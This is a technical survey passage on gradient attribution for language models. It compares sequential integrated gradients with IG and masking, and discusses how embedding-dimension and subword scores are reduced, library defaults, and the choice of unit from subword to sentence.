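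Averaged over the nine settings, SIG's comprehensiveness was 0.20 higher than IG's with a padding baseline but only 0.03 higher with the mask token. SIG's scores changed less between the two baselines than IG's did, which Enguehard takes as a sign of robustness, although SIG's comprehensiveness for RoBERTa on IMDB fell from 0.404 with mask to 0.291 with padding. Interpolating all the words together seems to make attributions much worse mainly when the baseline is poor.

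Whether DIG outperforms IG also depends on the baseline. In Enguehard's results, DIG beat IG in 25 of 27 comparisons with a padding baseline but lost in 26 of 27 with a mask-token baseline. Enguehard concludes that this seems to undermine Sanyal and Ren's intuition that the discreteness of the embedding space matters for explanations. The reversal is good evidence that DIG's path compensated for a bad baseline, but a path through actual embeddings could still behave differently.

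Enguehard also disputes the monotone rule that keeps DIG's path off those embeddings, because the sum approximating the integral still works when the path doubles back, as long as each gradient is multiplied by the signed step to the next point. The paper reports no test of such a path.

### The cost of one path per token

SIG needs a separate set of steps for every token. With 50 steps in each set, a 25-token sentence takes 1,250 gradients, compared with 50 for IG. In tint, Enguehard's code library, each backward pass covers the whole text, but the program keeps the result for only one position.

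To make the comparison fairer, Enguehard gave both methods the same amount of computation for BERT on SST-2, where sentences average about 25 words.

| Method | Steps | Log-odds | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 50 | −0.981 | 0.345 | 0.352 |
| IG | 250 | −0.999 | 0.352 | 0.355 |
| IG | 10 per word in the sentence | −0.998 | 0.351 | 0.352 |
| SIG | 10 | −1.14 | 0.373 | 0.322 |
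| SIG | 50 | −1.19 | 0.392 | 0.312 |

SIG with 10 steps beat IG with 250, so its advantage on this dataset doesn't come from extra computation.

When tokens are interpolated one at a time with a fixed number of steps, the number of gradients grows in proportion to the length of the text. Each gradient also takes longer to compute, so doubling the length increases the work roughly fourfold or more. On one Nvidia T4 graphics card, SST-2 and Rotten Tomatoes took about an hour per model. A sample of 2,000 IMDB reviews took two days for DistilBERT and about five days each for BERT and RoBERTa, or about three and a half minutes per review. Enguehard recommends using fewer steps for long texts.

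### Masking one word gives the same ranking

There is a much cheaper way to get the same word scores. Enguehard notes that SIG satisfies completeness separately for each word. Only token $t$ moves along its path, so the chain rule gives

$$\sum_i \mathrm{SIG}_{t,i} = F(x) - F(\bar x^{(t)}).$$

The right-hand side is the model's output on the text minus its output with that one word masked. With exact integration, SIG therefore ranks words in the same order as masking them one at a time, a method also called leave-one-out or occlusion. Masking needs no gradients. For a 25-token sentence, it takes 26 forward passes, one for the original and one for each masked version.

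Enguehard's experiments don't compare SIG with masking. With a finite number of steps, SIG can rank tokens differently from masking, but only because of approximation error. The natural way to check for this error is to compare each token's total with $F(x) - F(\bar x^{(t)})$, which is itself the exact score.

The equation also weakens Enguehard's explanation that SIG does well because its interpolated sentences stay close in meaning to the original. A word's total depends only on the two ends of its path, so any other path for that word, including one through discrete anchors, would give the same total, however strange the points in between. The important condition is that the other words stay in place at both ends.

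Gradients also give a score for each dimension of the embedding, which masking can't provide. These scores could show whether a few dimensions account for most of a word's effect. Unlike their sum, the individual scores depend on the path.

### Why erasure tests favour it

Exact SIG ranks words by how much the output changes when each is masked alone. No ranking could do better at finding the word with the largest drop in an erasure test that removed a single word, used the same replacement token and measured the same output. Enguehard's tests mask 20% of the words together, so SIG's success on them isn't guaranteed, but it is hardly surprising. That success shows that the effects of masking single words are a fair guide to the effect of masking several.

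Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, compared masking with IG directly. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on texts with none to all of the tokens masked, so that masked inputs would be familiar to it. They then masked the top-ranked tokens in stages, recomputing the importance scores after each stage, and measured how much faster performance fell than under random masking. A result of zero means the ranking is no better than random. Results can exceed 100 because masking tokens ranked by signed importance scores can push the model towards the wrong answer.

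| Method (signed) | SST-2 | bAbI-2 (artificial reasoning questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | −12 | 66 |
| IG | 106 | 136 |
| Masking one token at a time | 171 | 136 |
| Search for the best order of masking | 187 | 139 |

Masking was far better than IG on SST-2 but no better on bAbI-2. Madsen and colleagues expected masking methods to do well because the model had been trained on masked text.

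Masking is still useful to someone who wants to know what the model would output without a certain word, because it measures that directly. But the erasure results don't provide independent evidence that SIG's interpolation is better.

### What the scores no longer add up to

Unlike IG's scores, SIG's generally don't add up to the difference between the model's output on the text and its output on an all-mask input, because each SIG score compares the text with a different baseline. Using more steps can't eliminate this gap, which for BERT on SST-2 was 4.93 with 10 steps and 4.82 with 50, compared with 0.304 for IG with 50 steps.

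A two-word example shows why. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ each be 1 when its word is present and 0 when it is masked. In each row below, the output is 1 when both words are present and 0 when both are masked.

| How the words combine | $F$ | IG scores | SIG scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $(x_1 + x_2)/2$ | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |
| Either word is enough | $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$ | ½, ½ | 0, 0 |
| Both words are necessary | $x_1x_2$ | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |

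If a review calls a film both "superb" and "wonderful", either word may be enough for a confident positive prediction. Masking one changes almost nothing while the other remains, so both can score near zero under SIG. This is the saturation problem that IG was designed to solve, except that it arises between words rather than within one. When both words are necessary, SIG credits each with the whole effect.

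Madsen and colleagues' test reduces the problem by recomputing the scores after each round of masking, because the second word becomes important once the first is masked. The search in their table looks for the best masking order, which takes more computation.

Enguehard also says that SIG fails to preserve symmetry between words, but the paper's example doesn't show this. In the example, two words are identical and swapping them doesn't change the model's output. Masking either word must then have the same effect, so their scores are equal. But symmetry can fail between single coordinates of different words. Suppose one word has coordinates $a_1$ and $a_2$, another has $b_1$, and $F = (a_1 + b_1)\,a_2$. With every value at 1 and a baseline of 0, swapping $a_1$ and $b_1$ leaves $F$ unchanged, yet SIG gives ½ to $a_1$ and 1 to $b_1$.

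### Sequential IG on generative models

Enguehard suggests extending SIG to models such as GPT-2 by working through the tokens in turn, with earlier tokens fixed and any later ones masked. When the target is a generated token, the later tokens are those the model produced after it. A decoder-only model can't use them to predict the target, so in practice SIG would interpolate each token before the target in turn and hold the rest of the preceding text fixed.

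The number of gradients rises quickly because each generated token requires its own explanation. For a 200-token prompt and a 100-token answer, SIG with 10 steps takes about 250,000 gradients, compared with 5,000 for IG with 50 steps.

SIG might suit these models. Liu and colleagues found that points near a zero baseline, where all the embeddings are tiny, dominated IG's average. SIG avoids such points because it moves only one token at a time toward the baseline, so the model always has nearly all of its context.

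*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) tested SIG on six decoder-only models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The models completed factual statements (Known), predicted a related word despite a distracting sentence (LongRA), and continued biographies (WikiBio). The faithfulness scores below are averages over the six models, on a logarithmic scale where zero is the result for random attribution scores. For the last column, a larger model tried to guess the completions of the Known statements from the half of the words with the highest attribution scores.

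| Method | Known | LongRA | WikiBio | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 0.26 | 1.36 | 2.55 | 18% |
| IG | 0.48 | 2.25 | 1.78 | 20% |
| Gradient times input | 0.59 | 2.40 | 2.04 | 31% |
| Occlusion | 0.46 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 51% |

SIG did worse than IG on Known and LongRA for every model, but better on WikiBio for five of the six. On Known with Gemma 2 2B, it did worse than random. The LongRA results may contain an error, since eight of the ten methods have identical scores for the two Gemma models.

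The gap between SIG and occlusion is odd, because the two should nearly agree if they use the same replacement and target. One possible cause is how the software combines coordinate scores. Ghasemi Madani and colleagues ran both methods in Inseq, which by default takes the length of the score vector for gradient methods, not the sum of the scores. Scores of 3 and −3 sum to 0, which matches a word whose masking has no effect, but the vector's length is about 4.2. *Noiser* doesn't state how it combined the scores. Another possible cause is integration error. If SIG started from zero vectors, as IG did in this study, normalisation layers would concentrate much of the change in a small part of the path, where a few evenly spaced steps can miss it.

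The faithfulness measure also has a weakness, because it uses each token's score as the probability of keeping or removing that token. Huang and Chan showed that methods with higher average scores can therefore get better results just by keeping more words. Neither their corrected comparison nor Pramanik and colleagues' tests of HETA included SIG. A fairer test on decoder-only models would sum the coordinates, use the same replacement token for SIG and occlusion, and increase the number of steps until the two agree. Occlusion would then give the same word scores with far less computation.

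## How are the gradients of many embedding dimensions reduced to one score per token?

A gradient method gives each token one number per embedding dimension, but a heatmap shows only one number per token, so the program has to combine them. Different ways of combining them can reverse the ranking of two tokens, and popular software packages use different ways.

### The usual reductions

A program can reduce either the gradient $g$ or a vector $v$ of signed contributions. For gradient times input, $v_i = x_i g_i$, and for IG, $v_i$ is the IG score of dimension $i$. The last two columns below show the result of each reduction for two tokens, whose contributions are $(3, -3)$ and $(0.5, 0.5)$. The completeness column applies to IG.

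| Reduction | Formula | Keeps the sign | Keeps completeness | $(3, -3)$ | $(0.5, 0.5)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_i v_i$ | yes | yes | 0 | 1 |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i v_i$ | yes | only after multiplying by $d$ | 0 | 0.5 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1 norm) | $\sum_i \lvert v_i\rvert$ | no | no | 6 | 1 |
| Euclidean length (L2 norm) | $\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}$ | no | no | 4.24 | 0.71 |
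| Largest absolute value | $\max_i \lvert v_i\rvert$ | no | no | 3 | 0.5 |

Only the second token matters under the sum, but the first matters six times as much as the second under the L2 norm. The mean always ranks tokens in the same order as the sum, because it divides every token's sum by the same $d$. Inseq's *aggregation functions* (2023) include a variant of the maximum that returns the entry with the largest absolute value and keeps its sign, but that sign would be arbitrary for $(3, -3)$ because the two entries tie.

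When applied to the gradient alone, the norms measure sensitivity to different kinds of small change. The L2 norm gives the largest effect of a change of fixed length. The L1 norm gives the largest effect when every coordinate may move by up to the same tiny amount, and the largest absolute value gives it when only one coordinate may move. The mean of the gradient is the slope in the direction in which all coordinates rise equally. That direction has no special meaning. In BERT, moving the word embeddings in that direction can't affect the output, because they pass through a LayerNorm, which subtracts the mean. The gradient at the word embeddings therefore averages zero, apart from rounding errors.

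The length of the embedding vector also affects some scores. If an embedding doubles and its gradient stays the same, scores computed from gradient times input double, while scores computed from the gradient alone don't change. If the output depends only on the normalised embedding, however, doubling the embedding halves the gradient. Gradient times input then stays the same and the gradient norm halves, so tokens with short embeddings tend to get larger gradient norms.

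### What it means when contributions cancel

Suppose token A has the embedding $(3, 3)$ and the gradient $(1, -1)$, and token B has the embedding $(1, 1)$ and the gradient $(0.5, 0.5)$. Multiplying A's embedding by its gradient in each dimension gives contributions of 3 and −3. These may only reflect the choice of axes, rather than two strong effects in opposite directions. Rotating the embedding space by 45 degrees changes both the embedding and the gradient of each token.

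| | A, original axes | A, rotated | B, original axes | B, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (3, 3) | (4.24, 0) | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |
| Gradient | (1, −1) | (0, −1.41) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.71, 0) |
| Products | (3, −3) | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) |
| Sum of products | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| L2 norm of products | 4.24 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| L2 norm of gradient | 1.41 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

As in the earlier DIG example, a second network could use the rotated axes and still give the same outputs. But the L2 norm of the products ranks A first in one network and B first in the other, and the opposing effects of A disappear with the rotation. The sum of the products and the L2 norm of the gradient are the same in both networks.

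A token can also have real opposing effects that don't depend on the choice of axes. In a film review, "sick" could lower the predicted sentiment through its medical meaning and raise it through its slang meaning. If the model represented these meanings in different directions of the embedding space, a sum near zero would correctly reflect the balance between the two effects. The individual products can't show whether this has happened, because the axes may not line up with the meanings.

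Normalisation layers also make products cancel, as in the earlier RMSNorm example. The sum is then zero because slightly shrinking the embedding does not change the output, not because the token contains conflicting evidence.

### Finding shortcuts planted in training data

The shortcut study by Bastings and colleagues, which an earlier section used to compare IG baselines, is also the most direct test of reductions. The invented tokens that the researchers planted in the training texts determined the label by one of three rules:

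- With a single token, one of two invented tokens determines the label by its presence.
- With a token in context, the same token determines the label only if a further invented token also appears.
- With an ordered pair, both tokens appear and the one that comes first determines the label.

Bastings and colleagues illustrate an ordered pair with the tokens "zeroa" and "onea". A positive review is labeled negative if "zeroa" appears before "onea", but keeps its positive label if it contains "zeroa" without "onea". For the two-token rules, the training data also included texts with only one of the tokens and an unchanged label, so that the model had to learn the combination.

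The altered texts made each training set 20% larger. The datasets were SST-2 (about 20 tokens per text), IMDB (texts about ten times as long), and a set of Wikipedia comments (9% toxic). For each dataset and rule, the researchers trained a BERT model and an LSTM.

The researchers measured precision among the top k tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut, so a method that ranks one of two shortcut tokens in the top two scores 0.5. They also recorded how far down the ranking the last shortcut token appears. They tested the gradient with three reductions (L1 norm, L2 norm and mean), gradient times input with the sum, several versions of IG, and LIME. The averages below cover the nine combinations of dataset and rule. They use the logit as the target for gradient methods and the best-scoring setting for IG and LIME.

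| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L1 norm | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Gradient times input, sum | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| IG, sum | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| LIME | 0.83 | 0.85 |

On BERT, taking the mean of the same gradients instead of their norm more than halved precision. The choice between L1 and L2 norms made no visible difference, as expected if each token's gradient is spread over the dimensions in a similar pattern, since one norm is then a nearly constant multiple of the other. Using probabilities instead of logits made little difference to any of the gradient or gradient times input scores.

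The signed scores seem to have failed because of their signs. For BERT with single-token shortcuts on SST-2, gradient times input put the shortcut first in 29% of texts, and its average rank was 17. Its average rank in the other 71% must have been about 24, near the bottom of such short texts. So gradient times input usually gave the shortcut an extreme score, but often a negative one. Ranking tokens by the absolute value of the sum might have found many more shortcuts, but Bastings and colleagues didn't test this, or the norm of the products. They show a review in which "eastwood" gets the highest score of all tokens from the gradient's L2 norm and the lowest from gradient times input.

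For the LSTM, a norm was not always the best choice. Gradient norms found nearly all the single-token shortcuts on the two sets of film reviews, but their precision on two-token shortcuts was only about 0.5, which is consistent with regularly finding one token and missing the other. Gradient times input did better on most of the two-token shortcuts. Bastings and colleagues suspect that BERT's skip connections make its gradients less noisy than the LSTM's.

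They recommend the L2 norm of the gradient for checking whether a BERT classifier relies on simple token combinations. The results don't support a much broader recommendation, because each comes from a single training run, and the invented tokens were new to the model's vocabulary and fully determined the label. The test also scores methods only on whether they find important tokens, not on whether they show which class those tokens support.

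### The 2020 diagnostic study

Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues (2020), in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification*, compared the mean with the L2 norm on three tasks: film reviews, the sentiment of tweets, and whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. They used BERT, an LSTM and a convolutional network (CNN), and scored each method on five properties:

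- agreement with words that people had marked as important
- how well the scores predicted the model's confidence
- faithfulness when the top words were masked
- whether models that process a text similarly got similar explanations
- whether texts that a model processes similarly got similar explanations

They scaled each property to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the five. The figures below are averages over the three tasks.

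| Method | BERT | CNN | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, mean | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Gradient, L2 norm | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Gradient times input, mean | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Gradient times input, L2 norm | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Random scores | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

For gradient times input, the norm beat the mean in all nine combinations of task and model. The cancellation of positive and negative products explains this better than Atanasova and colleagues' suggestion that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens, because dividing every token's sum by the same number can't change the ranking. Their "mean" is the usual dot product divided by the number of embedding dimensions, so this is also a poor result for standard gradient times input.

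For the plain gradient, the mean did almost as well as the norm in Atanasova and colleagues' study but failed badly in the shortcut study. The software may explain the difference. Captum's plain-gradient method takes absolute values by default, and the mean of absolute values is the L1 norm divided by the number of dimensions. If Atanasova and colleagues used such a method, their mean discarded the signs, so positive and negative values could not cancel. According to Bastings and colleagues, Pezeshkpour and colleagues (2021) chose the mean based on earlier work and then found only 12 to 13% of the single-token shortcuts they had planted in SST-2.

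The combined score includes agreement with people, which is not evidence of faithfulness. Still, the L2 norm of gradient times input also did well on faithfulness for all three models on the sentence-pair task. The mean was better at predicting the CNN's confidence, which makes sense because a signed score can separate evidence for a class from evidence against it.

### Decoder-only models

Few studies compare reductions on models that generate text. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* compares them on 29,000 sentences in which the model must choose a singular or plural verb. The target is the logit of the chosen form minus the logit of the other form. The scores below show how often the verb's subject, which is the correct answer, was among the two highest-ranked tokens. The norm column gives the better result of the L1 norm and the squared L2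 norm, which slightly favours norms in the comparison.

| Model | Random | Gradient, norm | Gradient times input, sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 0.08 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| BERT large | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.28 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

The norm's large lead on BERT shrinks on GPT-2, and the norm does slightly worse on Llama, where neither score is much better than chance. AttnLRP, which changes the backward pass, scored 0.88 on the smaller Llama model and 0.89 on the larger. It also sums signed products over the embedding dimensions, so the gradients going into the sum are a more likely reason than the summing itself for ordinary gradient times input to fail on Llama.

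The paper also checked the signs of the scores, counting a positive score as correct for the subject and a zero or negative score as correct for any other token. On both Llama models, gradient times input was correct for 51% of tokens, compared with 50% for random scores. The paper describes this rule as inadequate, since words other than the subject can legitimately support the right verb.

In the erasure test by Liu and colleagues, described earlier, gradient length and gradient times input performed nearly equally on Llama 3.2 3B, and both did far better than random scores. That test measured whether the top-ranked tokens affect the output, not whether they include the grammatical subject. The shortcut study's clear result in favor of norms on BERT therefore doesn't extend to current models.

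Recent papers use different reductions. *ABLE* uses the signed dot product, *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses the L1 norm of the gradient as a comparison method, and *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) uses the L2 norm.

### Library defaults

Captum's class for gradient attribution on language models sums the signed scores over the embedding dimensions because, according to a comment in the code, IG's author "uses sum". Inseq gets many of its methods from Captum, but by default it takes the L2 norm and then divides the scores so that they add up to 1 for each generated token. For the two tokens at the start of this section, Captum would report 0 and 1, and Inseq would report 0.86 and 0.14. Both would label the result "integrated gradients" if the user had selected that method.

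Google's Learning Interpretability Tool offers both the L2 norm of the gradient and gradient times input. The norm has no sign, a limitation noted in the tool's tutorial. Google's tutorial for its Gemma models uses the L2 norm because it is simple, efficient and has performed well "in classification and other settings". The results on Llama weaken this argument for using the norm with generative models.

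### Scaling the scores for display

Most programs rescale token scores before colouring them. Suppose the tokens in the review "great cast, dull plot" have the following signed scores for a positive prediction.

| Step | great | cast | dull | plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2.0 | 0.4 | −1.8 | −0.1 |
| Divided by their total (0.5) | 4.0 | 0.8 | −3.6 | −0.2 |
| Divided by the total of absolute values (4.3) | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.42 | −0.02 |
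| Absolute values, as shares | 0.47 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Negatives clipped to zero, then as shares | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |

Dividing each token's score by the signed sum of all the scores expresses it as a share of the change in the output. These shares become huge when positive and negative scores nearly balance, and a negative sum reverses every sign. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values avoids both problems.

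Taking absolute values makes "dull" look like a reason for the positive prediction, almost as strong as "great". It also can't restore contributions that cancelled in the sum. A token with contributions $(3, -3)$ still scores 0. Clipping negative scores removes "dull" from the heatmap, so a mixed review looks like simple praise. The original GradCAM, a method developed for images, clips negative scores. Captum's version offers clipping as an option but leaves it off by default.

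Dividing by any total also hides how strong the scores were. If all four were a hundred times smaller, every row but the first would stay the same. In a heatmap of a whole generated answer where each output token has its own scale, as in Inseq's default, the prompt scores for a comma that hardly depended on the prompt can look as bright as those for a word that depended on it completely. Printing the unscaled total beside each output token would show the difference.

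### When to use a sum and when to use a norm

A signed sum is the right choice when the scores must add up to a change in the output, or when the reader needs to know which tokens lowered the output. For IG, it is also the only reduction in the table that allows the Delta check without rescaling. Sarpong and Commey note that some evaluations use completeness to measure faithfulness. A norm fails such a test by construction, whether or not it finds the right tokens.

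The L2 norm of the gradient is useful for finding influential tokens when the direction of their effect is unimportant or already known. *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025) uses it to look for hidden triggers, tokens that an attacker has trained a classifier to respond to. The case for taking a norm of gradient times input or IG is weaker. This method did well in the 2020 study, but its scores lose completeness and depend on the axes of the embedding space.

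For decoder-only models, there is too little evidence to use either choice without a check. Calculating both takes almost no extra compute, since they use the same gradients. If a token ranks high by one and low by the other, masking it and rerunning the model shows how much the output changes and in which direction.

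## Should scores be given to subwords, words, phrases or sentences?

A tokenizer often splits a word into pieces that mean nothing by themselves, and a gradient method gives each piece its own score. Enguehard gives the example of a review that reads "this is junk food cinema at its greasiest". The tokenizer splits "greasiest", and IG ranks the piece "gr" among the top 20% of tokens, while sequential IG ranks "ea" there instead. The two heatmaps seem to disagree, although both methods picked out the same word.

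Tokenizers don't always split words according to how they are built. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the example of "spending", which a tokenizer can split into "sp" and "ending". *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) used IG to study words with negating affixes, and found that models could combine a word's pieces and reach the right answer even when the split was wrong. Scores for individual pieces can still interest a researcher, because *DePass* (2025) suggests that a high score on one piece may show what triggers the model's memory of the whole word.

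### Combining the pieces of a word

Suppose a classifier calls a review negative, and the pieces of three words have the scores in the top row.

| Rule | "greasiest" (0.5, 0.4, −0.1) | "junk" (0.6) | "refreshing" (−0.7, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 0.27 | 0.6 | −0.25 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Signed maximum (largest absolute value, with its sign) | 0.5 | 0.6 | −0.7 |

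"Greasiest" scores higher than "junk" when subword scores are summed, but lower under every other rule. The plain maximum also makes "refreshing" look like evidence for a negative review.

Only the sum keeps completeness, because the three word scores then add up to 0.9, as the six piece scores do. For this reason, *Explaining News Bias Detection* (2025) sums the piece scores it gets from SHAP, a method that estimates Shapley values. But the sum tends to favour words with many pieces. If the piece scores were pure noise, the sum over four pieces would vary twice as much as a single score, so long words would appear more often at both ends of the ranking. The mean can understate words with many pieces, because two neutral pieces can dilute a decisive one.

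*Learning to Explain* (2026) gives each word the highest score among its subwords when it compares scores with words that people marked, so that the evaluation doesn't depend on how a method splits words. This puts all methods on the same units, but the split still affects the scores. If a word contributes 0.9, it scores 0.9 as a single piece but only 0.3 when the contribution spreads evenly over three pieces.

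Libraries also differ in the units they score. Interpreto's *Integrated Gradients* page lists tokens, words and sentences as possible units, and mean, maximum, minimum, sum and signed maximum as ways to combine token scores. The defaults are words and the mean, so the word scores generally don't add up to the change in the output unless the user selects the sum. Poché, Mullor and colleagues (2025) explain in *Interpreto* that they chose words as the default because subwords and special tokens can be hard to interpret. Their comparison table marks Captum and Inseq as lacking control over the unit, which is too harsh. Captum lets users define words, phrases or whole sentences as features of a prompt, and the toolkit paper *Inseq* (2023) describes functions that merge subwords into words.

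*Inseq* describes merging a word's pieces first and the embedding dimensions afterwards. The order makes no difference if both steps are sums, but it does if the dimensions are merged by taking the vector's length. For example, if two pieces have contributions of $(3, 0)$ and $(-3, 0)$, adding the pieces first gives a word score of 0, while taking their lengths first and then adding gives 6.

### Why adding word scores does not score a phrase

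Let $n$ and $g$ be 1 when "not" and "good" are present and 0 when they are masked, and suppose the output is

$$F = 2g - 3ng.$$

"Good" alone raises the output by 2, "not" alone doesn't change it, and together they lower it by 1. IG gives −1.5 to "not" and 0.5 to "good". These scores sum to −1, which is correct for the phrase, but they don't show that the total is negative because of an interaction of −3 between the two words. In a heatmap, "good" looks like mild evidence for a positive review.

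The sum can also be misleading when the phrase interacts with the rest of the text. Take an output of $x_1x_2x_3$, with all three words present, and score the first two as a phrase:

| Question | Score of the phrase |
|---|---|
| How much does the output drop when the phrase is masked? | 1 |
| What is the sum of its words' IG scores? | 2/3 |
| What is its Shapley value as a single unit? | 1/2 |

IG would still give 2/3 if we treated the phrase as a single unit, because its words already move together along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Adding up the Shapley values of the separate words also gives 2/3, but grouping the words before computing Shapley values can change the phrase's score.

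Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, score interactions directly with integrated Hessians. The idea is to apply IG twice. The first pass gives feature $i$ a score, and the second measures how much feature $j$ contributed to that score. For two different features the result is

$$\Gamma_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2 F\big(x' + \alpha\beta(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

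The terms, including each feature's term with itself, add up to the change in the output. For "not good", each of the two cross terms is $-3 \cdot \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = -0.75$, which leaves 1.25 for "good" and −0.75 for "not". Janizek and colleagues call these remainders main effects. But "not" has no effect alone in this example, so the main effects include half of the interaction, and the cross terms have the right sign but are too small.

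A DistilBERT sentiment model classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A convolutional network trained from scratch classified the same sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its interactions were mostly negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". In another sentence, DistilBERT had a large positive interaction between "painfully" and "funny". These examples are only single sentences, but they show how words combine to affect a prediction, which individual word scores can't show. Scoring pairs is harder for long texts, since 1,000 tokens form about 500,000 pairs.

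Hierarchical explanations score phrases of increasing size, usually along a parse tree. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, describe a version by Sikdar and colleagues that combines token scores into scores for the grammatical phrases containing those tokens. They doubt that this is sensible, because attribution methods tend to select different kinds of words. In two-word phrases such as "the ships", gradient times input selected the determiner in nearly half of the cases where the plain gradient selected the noun. A phrase score built from such token scores reflects this tendency, and it can't recover an interaction that the token scores didn't separate out.

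### Sentence scores and sentence length

For a long prompt and answer, token-level attribution produces a large table, with a row for each generated token and a column for each token before it. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, reduce this table to one score for each pair of sentences by averaging the entries that link a token in one to a token in the other. They then use these scores to trace influence through the model's reasoning.

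Averaging favours short sentences. Compare a prompt sentence of 4 tokens that score 0.2 each with one of 16 tokens that score 0.1 each:

| Rule | 4 tokens | 16 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| Sum divided by the square root of the length | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Mean | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Under the mean, the longer sentence scores half as much even though it contributed twice as much. Walker and Ewetz later rescale each row to add up to 1. This cancels the effect of the generated sentence's length, which is the same across its row, but not the effect of the earlier sentences' lengths. They also set negative entries to zero, so a sentence whose tokens have both positive and negative scores can end up with a score of zero.

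They don't test how much unequal lengths matter. The effect could be large in their mathematics problems, where the inserted distractor is the two-word sentence "Unrelated sentence." It could also distort comparisons between methods, because IG's scores are averaged, while their perturbation method directly measures the effect of removing whole sentences.

Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, split a model's reasoning into segments at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They add up the absolute IG scores in each segment and divide by the square root of its length to avoid favouring long segments. They take absolute values because a wrong attempt can have a negative score and still lead the model to the right answer.

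Dividing by the square root of length removes only part of the bias. Absolute values can't cancel, so their sum grows in proportion to length, and a segment four times as long with the same average still scores twice as high. The segments that Wang and colleagues classed as important made up about 33% of all segments but 45% of the tokens. They attribute this to unimportant segments often repeating earlier content or breaking off early. That may well be true, but the scoring rule would also favor longer segments.

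Sentences are also too coarse for some questions. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokenShapley* that sentence scores don't help a user who wants to trace a particular number, year or name in an answer.

### Does the unit change which method looks best?

*Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compares single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of spans. It tests BERT and BART, an encoder-decoder model, on two tasks where the model must decide whether one text supports or contradicts another. To make the comparison fair, the same number of tokens was removed or kept for each type of unit. The two models, two datasets and three scoring methods (attention, Shapley values and IG) gave 12 settings.

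Single tokens had the best comprehensiveness in seven settings and token pairs in five. Span pairs had the best sufficiency in seven settings and single tokens in three. This makes sense if the model can use a whole phrase more easily when the rest of the text is gone, but the phrase includes words whose removal changes little.

The choice of unit also affected how well the scoring methods performed. On comprehensiveness, IG beat random selection with single tokens and span pairs but mostly lost to it with token pairs. This may be partly because the method changes with the unit. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), the "IG" score for a token pair comes from applying a similar calculation to attention weights, and the score for a span pair is the average over its token pairs. A ranking of methods on tokens therefore may not hold for phrases.

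Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *More Than Words*, compared tokens with sentences using BERT-type classifiers. One test checked whether two models trained from different random starting points get similar explanations, as models that make the same predictions should. Another checked whether a trained model and a partly randomised one get different explanations. With SHAP, sentences did better than tokens in 8 of 12 settings on the first test and in 10 of 12 on the second. With IG, sentences did better in most settings on the first test but worse on the second. However, the similarity measure behaves differently depending on the unit. In a review of eight sentences, the top quarter is two sentences, so two explanations can share only none, one or both, which makes perfect agreement and complete disagreement far more likely than with hundreds of tokens.

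Zafar and colleagues also asked people to label texts with the help of highlighted words or sentences.

| Task | No highlights | Words | Sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, accuracy | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Promotional tone in Wikipedia articles, accuracy | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

Sentences did better than words both times, but neither difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. On film reviews, people did best with no highlights.

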